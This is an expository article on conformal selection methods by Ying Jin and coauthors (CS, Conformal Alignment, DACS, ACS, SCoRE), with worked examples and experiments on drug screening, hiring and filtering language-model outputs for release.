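# Ying Jin's extensions of conformal selection for power and diversity

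## Conformal selection and its use for filtering model outputs, 2022–2024

Conformal selection (CS) is a statistical method for choosing cases that are likely to meet some standard when their outcomes are not yet known. It keeps the expected share of wrong choices below a level the user sets beforehand, and it works with any prediction model, good or bad. Typical uses are selecting molecules for laboratory testing, applicants for interview and, since 2024, machine-generated text for release without human review. Ying Jin and Emmanuel Candès introduced the method in 2022, and Jin and other coauthors have since extended it.

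Jin earned her doctorate in statistics at Stanford in 2024 under Candès and Dominik Rothenhäusler and then held a postdoctoral fellowship at Harvard, according to the biography accompanying the Institute of Mathematical Statistics' *Model-free selective inference with conformal prediction*. Her faculty page, *Ying Jin*, lists her as an assistant professor of statistics and data science at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School.

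### The selection problem

A drug company has measured how strongly some molecules bind to a target and wants to find more strong binders in an untested library. Jin and Candès (2022) state this task in general form in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, published in the Journal of Machine Learning Research in 2023. Each case has features X and an outcome Y, and a case is good if Y exceeds a threshold c. The analyst knows both X and Y for the labelled cases and must select from m test cases for which only X is known. A test case with Y ≤ c is a null case, and selecting it is an error.

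The false discovery proportion (FDP) of a selected set is the fraction of its cases that are null, or zero if the set is empty. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected FDP over repeated draws of the data, and α is the user's target for it. Selecting nothing would meet any target, so a method also needs power, which is the expected share of the good test cases that it selects. CS guarantees that the FDR is at most α, but its power depends on the predictions.

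Conformal prediction, the older technique from which CS descends, gives each case a set of possible outcomes that contains the true one with a chosen probability, say 90%. This guarantee does not limit the error rate among cases selected using their sets, because coverage is an average over all test cases. Jin and Candès took 41,127 molecules screened for activity against HIV, of which about 3% were active, and selected every molecule whose set contained only "active". The sets had the intended coverage, but about four in five of the selected molecules were inactive. Even at 99% coverage, the error rate among the selected molecules exceeded 35%. Most of the sets contained both outcomes and so could not be wrong, while the errors fell on the few molecules that looked promising.

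### The procedure

CS assumes exchangeability, meaning that reordering the calibration and test cases would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one population satisfy this assumption, as does random sampling without replacement from a fixed library, which is how a company might choose the molecules it tests first. Jin's summary for the Institute of Mathematical Statistics calls exchangeability the method's most important assumption and notes that new drug candidates may well have different chemical scaffolds from the known ones.

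The analyst first splits the labelled data at random into a training set and a calibration set of n cases. A prediction model μ̂, trained only on the training set, gives higher scores to more promising cases.

Next comes the score, which combines the prediction with the outcome. Jin and Candès recommend a "clipped" score,

V(x, y) = M · 1{y > c} − μ̂(x),

where 1{y > c} equals one if the outcome is good and zero otherwise, and M is a constant large enough to put every good case above every null one. A calibration case gets the score V(X, Y). A test case has no known outcome, so the analyst plugs in the threshold and uses V(X, c) = −μ̂(X), which is the score the case would have if it were null.

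The conformal p-value of a test case measures how unusual that stand-in score is. It is one plus the number of calibration scores no larger than the stand-in, divided by n + 1. Because clipping has moved all the good calibration cases out of reach, only nulls can enter the count:

p = (1 + number of null calibration cases predicted at least as good as the test case) / (n + 1).

A small p-value means that hardly any known failures looked as promising as this case. The added one stands for the test case itself.

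Clipping affects power but not validity. Any score that never falls as y rises gives a valid p-value, including the plain residual y − μ̂(x). But with the residual, a good calibration case can raise a test case's p-value merely because its outcome fell short of a very high prediction. In Jin and Candès's simulations, the clipped score always had the highest power. They also show that, in large samples, the ideal model ranks cases by their probability of being good. A poor model leads to fewer discoveries, but the FDR guarantee still holds.

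Why is the p-value valid? Suppose the test case is in fact null. Its stand-in score is then its true score, and exchangeability makes every rank among the n + 1 scores equally likely. It follows that

P(p ≤ t and the case is null) ≤ t for every t between 0 and 1.

Conformal p-values guarantee only that the probability that a hypothesis is null and has p ≤ t is at most t. An ordinary p-value satisfies the stronger condition that, given that the hypothesis is null, p ≤ t has probability at most t. Conformal p-values may not satisfy this condition, because the outcome is itself random and depends on the same features as the prediction. Jin and Candès give an example in which more than 9% of null cases have p-values of 0.05 or less. The weaker guarantee is still enough for FDR control.

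The last step is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure (BH), a standard 1995 rule for selecting cases from their p-values. The analyst sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most αk/m, and selects the k cases with the smallest p-values. The p-values are dependent because they all use the same calibration cases. Jin and Candès prove that when the data are independent draws, this dependence is positive in a way that does not break FDR control, and they give a separate argument for data that are only exchangeable. Each of the m test cases adds at most α/m to the FDR, so the FDR is at most α. This bound holds for any sample size and any data distribution.

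### A small example

Take n = 19 calibration cases, m = 5 test cases and a target of α = 0.2. Suppose 0, 0, 1, 3 and 9 null calibration cases rank above the five test cases, respectively.

| Test case | Null calibration cases above it | p-value | BH cut-off | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.04 | yes |
| 2 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.08 | yes |
| 3 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.12 | yes |
| 4 | 3 | 0.20 | 0.16 | no |
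| 5 | 9 | 0.50 | 0.20 | no |

The third p-value is the last one below its cut-off, so CS selects three cases. These include the first case, even though its p-value is above its own cut-off, because BH selects every case up to the last one whose p-value is below its cut-off.

The same calculation is easier to understand as an estimate of the share of selected cases that are null. If the analyst stops after the third case, at a p-value of 0.10, the estimated number of nulls is about 0.10 × 5 = 0.5. That is 17% of the three selected cases, which is under the target. Stopping after the fourth gives an estimate of one null in four, or 25%, which is over the target.

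The example also shows how a small calibration set limits selection. With 19 calibration cases, no p-value can be smaller than 1/20, or 0.05, but selecting a single case requires a p-value of at most 0.04. CS must therefore select either no cases here or at least two, however good the best one looks.

On the HIV molecules, the realised FDR was very close to its target. Over 100 random splits, Jin and Candès measured an FDR of 0.096 with α = 0.1 and 0.495 with α = 0.5. Power was modest, as CS found 8% of the active molecules at α = 0.1 and 41% at α = 0.5, selecting about 26 and 240 of some 8,000 test molecules respectively. They used a small neural network trained for only three passes through the data, so a better predictor might have increased power.

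### Why the calibration data must stay out of the score

The argument for the p-value requires that swapping a null test case with a calibration case changes nothing, which holds only if the score treats the two alike.

If an analyst who is short of labels also trains μ̂ on the calibration cases, the model will tend to give low predictions to the failures among them. A null test case was not used in training, so it outranks more of the calibration nulls than it should, and its p-value is too small.

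Choosing between ready-made scores causes a similar problem. An analyst might run CS with each of several models and keep the one that selects the most cases, but that model may have come out ahead by chance on these particular calibration and test cases. When Bai and Jin (2024) tried this in *Optimized Conformal Selection*, they observed drastic violations of the FDR target. They point out that reusing the data also undermines the positive dependence that BH relies on, so correcting the individual p-values would not be enough.

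### Conformal Alignment

*Conformal Alignment* (Gui, Jin and Ren, NeurIPS 2024) applies CS to the outputs of foundation models, the large pretrained models that generate text and other content. Here, each test case is a prompt with its generated output. CS selects which outputs to release, and the rest go to a human expert. The method does not change the generating model.

The method needs a set of prompts with trusted references, such as a radiologist's report on the same X-ray. Comparing each output with its reference gives an alignment indicator, a yes-or-no label for whether the two agree well enough. The user trains a lightweight predictor of this indicator on part of the data, and logistic regression is often enough. CS uses the rest as calibration data to select which new outputs to release. The FDR is then the expected share of released outputs that would fail if compared with a reference.

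Gui and colleagues test the method with two criteria for alignment. For question answering, an answer counts as aligned if its ROUGE-L score against the reference is at least 0.3. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words two texts share. For chest X-rays, the CheXbert program assigns the generated report and the radiologist's report 14 yes-or-no labels each, and the generated report counts as aligned if at least 12 match.

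"Aligned" therefore means that an output agrees with a reference, not that the model has good values or intentions. The value of the guarantee depends on the quality of that comparison. One question in the experiments was which club Sally Bowles works at in the film *Cabaret*. The model answered "Kit Kat Klub", but the reference was "KitKat", so the answer counted as not aligned. Its predicted score was above the release threshold, so this correct answer would count as a false discovery. The X-ray criterion can make the opposite error, because a report may differ from the radiologist's on two labels and still pass. Gui and colleagues acknowledge that CheXbert and human evaluators can disagree, and suggest using human labels instead.

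The question-answering experiments used two open models from 2022 and 2023, OPT-13B and LLaMA-2-13B-chat. To build features for the predictor, Gui and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each question, measured how much they agreed, and asked the model how likely its own answer was to be true. The FDR always stayed within its target on 8,000 trivia questions. Power at α = 0.05 reached about 0.50 with LLaMA-2 but was close to zero with OPT, which gave many more wrong answers.

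A simpler filter released an answer whenever the model put the probability of its being true at 1 − α or more. Because the models were overconfident, this filter missed its FDR target, and it also had less power than CS. The comparison is useful because asking a model to check itself is the easiest way to filter its outputs. The FDR guarantee still held when CS set the threshold and used the same self-assessment as one feature among several.

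For X-ray reports, the FDR again stayed within its target, but power was lower than for trivia. In both tasks, about 500 examples with references were enough for the method to work well.

### Limits of the guarantee

FDR is an average over repeated draws, so the FDP of one batch can be well above α. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (Song, Jin and Candès, 2026) gives an upper bound on the realised FDP that holds at every p-value cut-off at once with a chosen probability, so the user can pick the cut-off after seeing the data. In a drug–target experiment at 90% confidence, the bound held at all cut-offs in 92 of 100 runs, though it can be loose at any single cut-off.

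The guarantee can also fail when calibration and test cases differ, for instance when a company's archive contains many successes and its new library contains few. Choi (2026), in *Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift*, shows that CS still controls the FDR if nulls are at least as common in the calibration population as in the test population and their scores have the same distribution in both. If the share of nulls rises from 20% in the calibration population to 80% in the test population, the FDR can reach nearly 40% when the target is 10%. Calibrating on nulls alone, or on a small labelled sample from the test population, restores control but greatly reduces power. In a solubility-screening experiment with those proportions, calibrating on nulls alone cut the FDR from 39% to 4% and power from 72% to 8%, while calibrating on 500 newly labelled cases from the test population gave an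 FDR of 8% and power of 15%.

### What conformal selection left open

Even when the guarantee holds, the analyst must choose a score before seeing how well it selects. Drug researchers can now choose among many pretrained models, and Bai and Jin note that it is often unclear beforehand which will work best. Their method, Optimized Conformal Selection (OptCS), lets the analyst use the data to help make that choice while keeping the FDR guarantee.

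Splitting also uses up labels, which are expensive when they come from radiologists or laboratories. The main trivia experiments used 70% of the labelled examples for tuning and training and the other 30% for calibration. Gui and colleagues found some loss of power when they moved the split far in either direction, because too little training data makes the predictor worse and too little calibration data makes the p-values coarse.

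The remaining difficulty is that the selected set may contain many similar molecules. CS ranks cases by their individual predictions, and similar molecules tend to get similar predictions, so they tend to be selected together. In *ACS* (2025), Jin and coauthors treat this crowding as highly likely whenever the score is fixed in advance. A chemist cannot safely thin out the set by hand, because a subset of a selection with a controlled FDR need not have a controlled FDR, as Nair, Jin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Diversifying conformal selections*. If ten selected molecules include one null, and the chemist discards four of the good ones as near-duplicates, the FDP rises from 10% to about 17%.

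## Selecting a diverse set, 2025

However good its score is, CS does nothing to avoid selecting many near-copies. Similar compounds tend to share a biological mechanism, so testing ten of them may teach a chemist little more than testing one. An employer may likewise want a shortlist of people from different backgrounds. In June 2025 Nair and colleagues proposed diversity-aware conformal selection (DACS), which prunes a CS selection to make it more diverse while keeping the FDR guarantee. The user supplies the measure of diversity, which can use features that the prediction model doesn't. For instance, an employer could diversify a shortlist by gender without using gender in the predictions.

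Thinning a selection by hand can break that guarantee, most severely when the errors are the unusual cases. If CS selects 18 good molecules that are near-copies of each other and two null ones that resemble nothing else, keeping one near-copy and both null molecules raises the FDP from 10% to 67%.

### Three measures of diversity

Nair and colleagues work with three measures, though DACS accepts any other. Two of them need a similarity for every pair of cases, such as the Tanimoto coefficient, which chemists use to compare molecules. For a set S of |S| cases, let T(S) be the sum of the similarities over all ordered pairs in S, including each case paired with itself. Then

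Sharpe ratio = |S| / √T(S), or zero if S is empty,

Markowitz objective = |S| − (γ/2) · T(S).

The Sharpe ratio and the Markowitz objective both come from finance, where investors use them to build diversified portfolios. Ten unrelated cases, each with similarity 1 to itself and 0 to the others, have a total similarity T of 10 and a Sharpe ratio of about 3.2. Ten near-copies have T close to 100 and a Sharpe ratio of about 1, no better than one case alone. In the Markowitz objective, the user-chosen γ controls how heavily similarity counts. At γ = 0.1, the unrelated cases score 9.5 and the near-copies 5. Above γ = 0.2, the near-copies score less than zero, so selecting nothing is better than selecting all ten.

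The underrepresentation index applies when cases fall into C categories. It is the share of the least-represented category:

underrepresentation index = min over categories c of N_c(S) / |S|,

where N_c(S) is the number of selected cases in category c. An empty set scores −1/C, and the best possible score is 1/C. The index ignores size. With two categories, a pair with one case from each scores 0.5, and so does an evenly split set of a hundred.

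### Conformal selection with e-values

DACS replaces p-values with e-values. An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence that a case is good, with larger values meaning stronger evidence, and it must satisfy

E[e · 1{the case is null}] ≤ 1.

To obtain e-values, rank all n + m calibration and test cases together by score, most promising first, and draw a cut below the top t. Let k be the number of calibration cases inside the cut. Each test case inside gets the e-value

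e = (n + 1) / (1 + k),

and each test case outside gets zero. With the clipped score, k counts only null cases at any cut strict enough to be useful. A large e-value means that few known failures ranked this high.

CS itself fits this description. It starts with the widest cut, which includes everything, and tightens it one case at a time. If r test cases are inside the cut, the estimated share of nulls among them is m(1 + k) / ((n + 1)r). CS stops at the first cut where this estimate is at most α and selects all r test cases inside it.

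DACS may stop later, at a stricter cut, because the e-values stay valid there too. To see why, follow one null test case as the cut tightens. At the start all n calibration cases are inside, and its e-value is (n + 1)/(n + 1) = 1. Suppose that it is still inside some later cut along with k calibration cases. By exchangeability, each of these k + 1 cases is equally likely to be the next of them to drop out. With probability 1/(k + 1) the test case drops out, and its e-value falls to zero. Otherwise a calibration case drops out, and the e-value rises to (n + 1)/k. The average after this step is

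k/(k + 1) × (n + 1)/k = (n + 1)/(k + 1),

which is the e-value before the step. (If k = 0, the e-value can only fall.) The e-value therefore behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who decides when to leave using only the rounds already played cannot raise the expected winnings. Mathematicians call such a rule a stopping time, and Nair and colleagues prove that every stopping time gives valid e-values.

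The rule may use the diversity features of all the cases in ranked order, and which of the cases outside the cut came from the calibration set. It may not use which of the cases inside the cut are calibration cases. An analyst who had that information could look at every possible cut and pick the one that gives a test case its largest e-value. For a null case among 99 null calibration cases, this would give an average e-value of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/100, or about 5.2, but the guarantee requires an average of at most 1.

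### Which subsets are safe

The second ingredient is a condition called self-consistency. A selected set R satisfies it if

e_i ≥ m / (α|R|) for every case i in R.

Any self-consistent set R has an FDR of at most α. Each null case i in R adds 1/|R| to the FDP, and self-consistency requires 1/|R| to be at most αe_i/m. The expected value of e_i, counted only when case i is null, is at most 1, so each of the m test cases adds at most α/m to the FDR. This argument holds however the analyst chose R, so DACS can search all self-consistent sets for the most diverse one.

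All the test cases inside a given cut have the same e-value, so the condition reduces to two simple requirements. Every selected case must lie inside the cut, and their number must be at least

K = m(1 + k) / (α(n + 1)), rounded up.

This example uses α = 0.2, n = 99 calibration cases and m = 20 test cases of two types, A and B.

| | Cut where CS stops | A stricter cut |
|---|---|---|
| Test cases inside | 10 (8 A, 2 B) | 8 (6 A, 2 B) |
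| Null calibration cases inside | 9 | 3 |
| e-value | 100/10 = 10 | 100/4 = 25 |
| Smallest permitted selection, K | 10 | 4 |
| Most balanced selection | 8 A, 2 B | 2 A, 2 B |
| Underrepresentation index | 0.2 | 0.5 |

At the first cut, all ten cases must stay. Keeping only two of each type would require an e-value of 25, but each case has an e-value of 10. Moving to the second cut removes six nulls but only two test cases, so the evidence for the remaining cases is much stronger and any four or more of them may be selected. Selecting two of each type gives a perfectly balanced set, with six fewer cases than at the first cut.

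An analyst who compares the table's two columns and then picks the right-hand one has used hindsight, so the guarantee no longer applies. The stricter cut is legitimate only if a stopping rule reaches it without looking ahead. At the first cut, such a rule can use the types of the 19 cases inside the cut and the fact that nine of them are calibration cases. It cannot use the fact that the test cases divide into eight A and two B, or that most of the nulls are about to drop out.

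### Choosing when to stop

At each cut, DACS compares the diversity it can expect from stopping there with what it can expect from going on. It starts where CS stops and considers only stricter cuts. For a cut with t cases inside, k of them calibration cases, let D_t(k) be the expected diversity of the best self-consistent set. Let G_t(k) be the expected diversity if DACS makes the best possible decisions from that cut onward. At the last cut there is no choice left, so G_1(k) = D_1(k). The rest follow by working backwards:

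G_t(k) = max{ D_t(k), ((t − k)/t) · G_{t−1}(k) + (k/t) · G_{t−1}(k − 1) }.

The first term in the braces is the value of stopping. The second is the value of tightening the cut by one case, which removes a test case with probability (t − k)/t and a calibration case with probability k/t. After computing the sequence G, known as the Snell envelope, DACS tightens the cut on the real data one case at a time, stops at the first cut where D_t(k) equals G_t(k), and selects the most diverse self-consistent set there.

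In the example, the first cut has t = 19 and k = 9. With probability 9/19, the next case removed is a calibration case, which lowers the smallest permitted selection, K, from ten to nine. Otherwise, with probability 10/19, it is a test case, and no selection is possible at that cut because only nine test cases remain and K is still ten. DACS can move to stricter cuts but cannot return to the first one, so it may select nothing on data where CS would have selected ten cases.

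DACS computes these probabilities as if the calibration and test cases inside the cut were randomly shuffled. This is an approximation, because the calibration cases there are all null, while some of the test cases are good and will tend to rank higher. Nair and colleagues argue that the approximation is close when nearly all cases are null, as in a typical drug library. If it is poor, the probabilities will be inaccurate and DACS may stop at a cut that offers less diversity. The FDR guarantee still holds, because it applies to any stopping time.

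### Shortcuts for general measures

DACS can do all of this exactly for the underrepresentation index. Its running time grows at most roughly as the cube of n + m and hardly depends on the number of categories.

Other measures are much harder. D_t(k) is an average over every way of labelling k of the t cases as calibration cases, and each labelling requires finding the most diverse permitted set. Even the small example has 92,378 labellings at its first cut. Nair and colleagues therefore average over a random sample of a few hundred labellings and consider stopping at only some of the cuts. Both shortcuts can reduce diversity, but neither affects the FDR guarantee. Their own solvers also ran 13 to 111 times faster than the commercial solver MOSEK in two of their simulations. Jin and other coauthors, whose *ACS* followed a month later, still call the approach "complex recursive optimization"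 and instead diversify by re-ranking cases during screening.

One shortcut in DACS weakens the guarantee. Searching for the best set is very slow if each case must be either in or out, so DACS gives each case a weight between 0 and 1, then selects it at random with a probability equal to its weight. The size of the final set therefore varies, and each error counts for more when the set is small. Nair and colleagues prove that the FDR is still at most 1.3α. The factor of 1.3 comes from the maximum of (1 + 1/x)(1 − e^(−x)), where x is the expected number of other cases selected. The maximum occurs near x = 1.8, and by x = 20 the expression has fallen to 1.05, so the inflation matters mainly for very small selections. Running DACS at α/1.3 would restore the exact guarantee, but Nair and colleagues advise against this because the FDR stayed below α in all their experiments.

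### Results for hiring, drugs and simulated data

The hiring test used a public dataset of 215 candidates that recorded who was hired. A gradient boosting model predicted hiring from every feature except gender, and DACS diversified on gender with the underrepresentation index. Nair and colleagues imagined an established company with 125 calibration cases choosing among 45 applicants, and a new one with 45 calibration cases choosing among 125. Over 1,000 random splits, DACS made more balanced selections than CS in both settings and at every α tested, with the largest gains at high α. In some cases it selected substantially fewer candidates. The comparison of gender shares excludes runs in which a method selected nobody, which makes methods that often select nobody look better.

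The results for drugs were weaker. Nair and colleagues used 2,874 pairs of a drug and a target G protein-coupled receptor, split 250 times into 2,156 for training, 503 for calibration and 215 for testing. Because raw diversity scores are hard to interpret, they ranked each selection against the diversity-optimised sets available at every possible stopping point in the same data. DACS did only marginally better than CS on the Sharpe ratio. The two methods often tied, and both usually ranked low. The advantage of DACS on the Markowitz objective grew with γ, as expected, since a high γ favours small sets and DACS can only make the set smaller.

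This experiment also used a very lenient target of α = 0.5, because CS selected very few pairs at stricter levels. A pair counted as good if its binding strength exceeded the median for the same protein in the training data. Roughly half of all pairs would meet that standard, so choosing pairs at random would give an FDR of about 50%. With the relaxation, the formal bound was 65%, although the measured FDR stayed below 50%. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how DACS would perform in a screen where active molecules are rare and errors are expensive.

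To test DACS with the underrepresentation index, Nair and colleagues simulated six clustered populations, with 500 calibration cases, 300 test cases and 250 repetitions each. When DACS selected anything, its selections were on average more evenly spread over the clusters than those of CS, and in many settings the spread was almost perfectly even. In some settings, however, DACS returned an empty set more often than CS did. In one population at α = 0.05, its average index was lower than that of CS when empty sets were included.

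Nair and colleagues trace most of these failures to small CS selections, which leave DACS few cases to remove. When they cut the number of test cases from 300 to 100, DACS brought little or no improvement in many settings. Poor predictions also hurt, as when they replaced the neural network with a simple linear regression. DACS is thus most useful when CS already selects many cases and the user can most easily do without some of them.

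Four more simulations tested the other two measures. DACS beat CS on the Markowitz objective in all four. Its advantage on the Sharpe ratio depended on the population and α. In one population with a high α, it did no better than CS, even though other stopping points would have given more diverse sets.

### Buying diversity with a higher error rate

At a given α, DACS can only remove cases from the CS selection. If CS at α = 0.05 selects no molecules from some chemical family, DACS at α = 0.05 cannot add one. DACS can reach such cases only if α is raised, which widens the CS selection. In the hiring data, diversity rose steadily with α. In three of the simulated populations, raising α from 0.05 to 0.35 made the DACS selections increasingly diverse, and DACS at 0.35 selected at least as many cases as CS at 0.05, though with a guarantee seven times looser.

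The user must make this trade before seeing the results. Running DACS at several levels and keeping the best-looking set invalidates FDR control, and Song and colleagues warn that even moving from 0.05 to 0.1 after finding too few discoveries does so. The method in *Beyond Fixed False Discovery Rates* (Zhu and Simeone, 2026) lets the user pick any of a series of nested selections after seeing the data. It uses e-values that do not depend on α to produce the selections, each with an estimated FDP. It guarantees that the ratio of the true FDP to the estimate is at most one on average, but each selection consists of the top-ranked cases, so the method does not make the set more diverse.

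Nair and colleagues did not test DACS on generated text or images, so any use there is an inference from the general theory. DACS would make no sense for the X-ray reports in *Conformal Alignment*, because every patient needs a report, however similar it is to someone else's. It could more plausibly help a company that generates thousands of candidate entries for a help page and wants to publish a small, varied set that experts would mostly approve. CS might select dozens of near-identical answers to the most common question, and DACS could use a measure of text similarity to select fewer of them. The company would first have to check exchangeability, since answers to the same prompt resemble each other more than answers to different prompts do.

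## Revising the ranking during selection and controlling graded errors, 2025–2026

DACS can only remove cases from a CS selection, because it keeps the ranking that CS used. Adaptive conformal selection (ACS) lets the analyst change the ranking during selection, so it can also select cases that CS would have missed. Yu Gui, Ying Jin, Yash Nair and Zhimei Ren proposed it in July 2025 in *ACS*.

### Screening from the bottom up

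ACS puts the n calibration cases and m test cases into one pool and screens them out one at a time, starting with the least promising. Before each removal it computes the same FDP estimate as CS:

estimated FDP = m/(n + 1) × (1 + null calibration cases left) / (test cases left).

Like CS, ACS stops screening as soon as the estimate is at most α and selects every remaining test case. CS fixes the whole ranking in advance, but each step requires only the next case to remove, so ACS lets the analyst decide the rest of the order later.

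Suppose that n = 99, m = 50 and α = 0.1, and that 11 null calibration cases and 30 test cases are left. Six of the 30 are null, though the analyst does not know this. The estimate is 50/100 × 12/30, or 20%, so screening continues. A good model might next remove seven null calibration cases and four null test cases. The estimate would then be 50/100 × 5/26, or 9.6%, and ACS would select 26 cases, 24 of them good. A poorer model might remove ten good test cases as well. That would leave 16 test cases and an estimate of 15.6%, so screening would continue.

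### What the analyst may see

ACS first shuffles the pool so that a case's position does not reveal where it came from. The analyst may then use the following information to decide which case to remove next.

| Cases | What the analyst may use |
|---|---|
| Labelled cases set aside for initial training | features and outcomes |
| Calibration cases already screened out | features and outcomes |
| Test cases already screened out | features, plus outcomes if an expert supplies them |
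| Good calibration cases still in the pool | features and outcomes |
| Null calibration cases and test cases still in the pool | features and the number of each kind, but not which is which |

The restriction in the last row protects the guarantee. In the example, an analyst who could recognise the null calibration cases could remove six of them straight away. The estimate would fall to 10% and screening would stop, but six of the 30 selected cases would be null, an FDP of 20%.

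An analyst who cannot tell the two kinds apart has no such advantage. If the next case removed is null, exchangeability makes it equally likely to be any of the 17 nulls left. Consider the ratio

(null test cases left) / (1 + null calibration cases left),

which is 6/12, or 0.5. With probability 11/17 the null that goes is a calibration case, and the ratio rises to 6/11. With probability 6/17 it is a test case, and the ratio falls to 5/12. The average of the two outcomes is again exactly 0.5. Removing a good case leaves the ratio unchanged, and once no null calibration cases are left it can only fall.

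The ratio is thus a supermartingale, so it never rises on average. As with the e-values in DACS, no stopping time can raise its expected value. Its expected starting value is at most m/(n + 1). When screening stops, the true FDP is at most α(n + 1)/m times the ratio, so the FDR is at most α. The proof holds however the analyst chooses each removal, provided the choice uses only the permitted information.

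### Refitting and switching models

The simplest use of this freedom is to retrain the prediction model during screening. Each calibration case that leaves the pool becomes a training example, and the updated model ranks the remaining cases. Retraining at every step would be slow, so the *ACS* experiments retrain every 10 or 20 steps.

The analyst can also switch between kinds of model. For each candidate model, ACS runs trial rounds of CS, using the labelled cases already seen as both training and calibration data and the remaining pool as the test set. It then adopts the model that selects the most cases on average. The trials are legitimate because they never use information about which cases in the pool are test cases.

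Jin and coauthors simulated 100 test cases, with 200, 500 or 1,000 cases for calibration and the same number for initial training, and repeated each setting 1,000 times at α = 0.1. ACS had higher power than CS with all three kinds of model they tried, and the gain was largest when there were few labels or the data were noisy. Switching models during screening also beat CS with any one of the three. It beat a simpler rule that picked the model with the lowest training error, but that rule is a weak comparison because it favours models that overfit.

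The first new labels in ACS come from the bottom of the ranking, where the model already predicted failures, and they may improve the model less than labels from borderline cases would. The analyst can also train on the good calibration cases still in the pool, but Jin and coauthors found that this did not significantly improve power.

### Mixing quality with diversity

The ranking need not depend on predicted quality alone. To diversify a selection, ACS can score each remaining case as

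(1 − λ) × predicted probability of being good + λ × diversity score,

and remove the case with the lowest total. The user chooses λ between 0 and 1. The diversity score comes from an optimisation that looks for a weighting of the remaining cases in which those likely to be good resemble each other as little as possible. ACS recomputes it as the pool shrinks, so if many molecules of one type have already gone, the survivors of that type can move up the ranking. A poor diversity score can make the selection less useful but cannot break the FDR guarantee.

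In a simulation with 200 test cases and λ = 0.3, the correctly selected cases were much less alike than under CS or under ACS with λ = 0 at the same power. Diversification reduced power somewhat relative to ordinary ACS, but power was still higher than with CS. DACS could not have both reduced similarity and increased power relative to CS. Raising λ to 0.4 or 0.5 reduced similarity further and slightly reduced power.

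The drug experiment was less demanding. Jin and coauthors randomly split a set of drug–receptor pairs 250 times into 113 for training, 113 for calibration and 225 for testing, and set λ to 0.8. A pair counted as good if its binding strength exceeded the 20th to 35th percentile for the same receptor in the training data, so most pairs were good. The FDR targets ran from 25% to 40%, and in 13 of the 16 combinations of percentile and target, selecting every pair would have roughly met the target. Their method selected drugs that were less alike than those CS selected, but the gap between the methods narrowed in the easiest settings, where both had power at or near one.

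### Learning from rejected outputs

When experts review the outputs that a filter holds back, ACS can train on their verdicts as new labels before screening ends. This preserves the guarantee because a test case that has left the pool can no longer be selected, and its outcome does not reveal which of the remaining cases are test cases.

This use suits the radiology example, because a radiologist must read the rejected X-rays anyway. The experiments assume that each label arrives as soon as its case leaves the pool. A hospital would have to pause screening while radiologists finished a batch, or carry on with whatever labels had arrived. ACS cannot yet handle cases that arrive one by one, so all the test cases must be available at the start.

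Jin and coauthors tested ACS on the same kinds of output as *Conformal Alignment*, with the same criteria for agreement with a reference. OPT-13B and LLaMA-2-13B-chat answered trivia questions from TriviaQA and CoQA's conversational questions about passages of text. The reference X-ray reports came from MIMIC-CXR, a hospital dataset, and a model that combined an image encoder with GPT-2 generated the reports to be checked. Newer models have long superseded all three generators, so the experiments test the statistical method and do not show how often a current model can be trusted.

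Each run had 1,000 test cases and 100, 500 or 1,000 labelled ones. Of the labelled cases, a tenth were used to train the initial predictor, a fifth to tune its features, and the rest for calibration. The predictor was a logistic regression, a random forest or an XGBoost forest. Over 200 runs, at α = 0.1 and other targets, both ACS and CS kept the FDR within its target, and ACS had more power. The gains were largest with 100 labelled cases, strict targets and XGBoost, which needs the most training data. Expert labels on rejected outputs raised power further, again mostly when labelled cases were few.

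The pattern was similar on X-ray reports. The three kinds of predictor performed about equally well, so choosing among them using the training data alone helped little, but ACS with model switching still improved noticeably on CS.

Part of the advantage comes from how the experiment divided the labels. With 100 labelled cases, the initial predictor had just ten training examples, and only ACS could add to these during screening. A CS user with so few labels would probably put more of them into training, as Gui and colleagues did in their main trivia experiments for *Conformal Alignment*, so the gain over a well-planned CS analysis may be smaller.

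A small calibration set also still limits ACS. With 70 calibration cases and 1,000 test cases, the estimated FDP cannot fall to 10% unless at least 141 test cases remain, even if no null calibration cases are left, so either method must release at least 141 outputs or none.

### ACS or OptCS

OptCS, the method Bai and Jin proposed in 2024, also reuses labelled data to improve the score, but does so before selection begins. It can choose among existing scores or train a new one, and it keeps the p-values valid by treating the calibration cases and each test case symmetrically.

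One clear attraction of OptCS for a user who wants only power is that one version of it trains the model on every calibration label, with the unknown test outcomes filled in as null. ACS never trains on the null calibration cases still in the pool when it stops. Those are the failures that look most like successes, and a model could probably learn a lot from them.

That version of OptCS can require a lot of computation because it trains one model for each calibration and test case. With 700 calibration cases and 1,000 test cases, it needs 1,700 fits for each kind of model. ACS needs at most about 85 if it uses a fixed kind of model and refits it every 20 steps. Bai and Jin also offer a variant that needs only one fit, so computation alone is not enough to choose between the two methods.

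*ACS* instead focuses on flexibility, letting users change their preferences partway through, pursue diversity and add new expert labels. Its experiments use CS as the baseline and do not include OptCS, so they don't show whether ACS or OptCS finds more good cases. A hospital that collects radiologists' corrections as it works has more to gain from ACS than a chemist with a fixed library and a choice of pretrained models, who has little need for a changing ranking.

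### From wrong cases to graded errors

All the methods so far treat each selected case as either right or wrong, which is crude for a document that can contain several errors. Under the 12-of-14 criterion in *Conformal Alignment*, an X-ray report with two wrong labels counts the same as a perfect one, and a report with three wrong labels counts the same as one with ten.

Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, replace the yes-or-no error with a risk L between 0 and 1. Their method, Selective Conformal Risk control with E-values (SCoRE), appeared in March 2026. The risk might be a weighted count of wrong findings in a report, the money wasted on an inactive molecule or the squared error of a forecast, scaled to that range.

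SCoRE offers two guarantees. The marginal deployment risk is the expected risk that an incoming case adds through its release, with zero for a case that is withheld:

marginal deployment risk = E[L · 1{the case is released}].

The selective deployment risk is the expected average risk among the released cases:

selective deployment risk = E[total risk of released cases / number of released cases],

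with the fraction set to zero if nothing is released. If every risk is 0 or 1, this is the FDR.

Suppose a system releases three reports with risks 0, 0.1 and 0.2. Their average risk, 0.1, counts towards the selective deployment risk. If the three came from a batch of ten, their total risk of 0.3 is 0.03 per incoming report, and this figure counts towards the marginal deployment risk. Under a yes-or-no rule, the FDP would be 67% if any error made a report a failure, but zero if risks up to 0.2 were acceptable.

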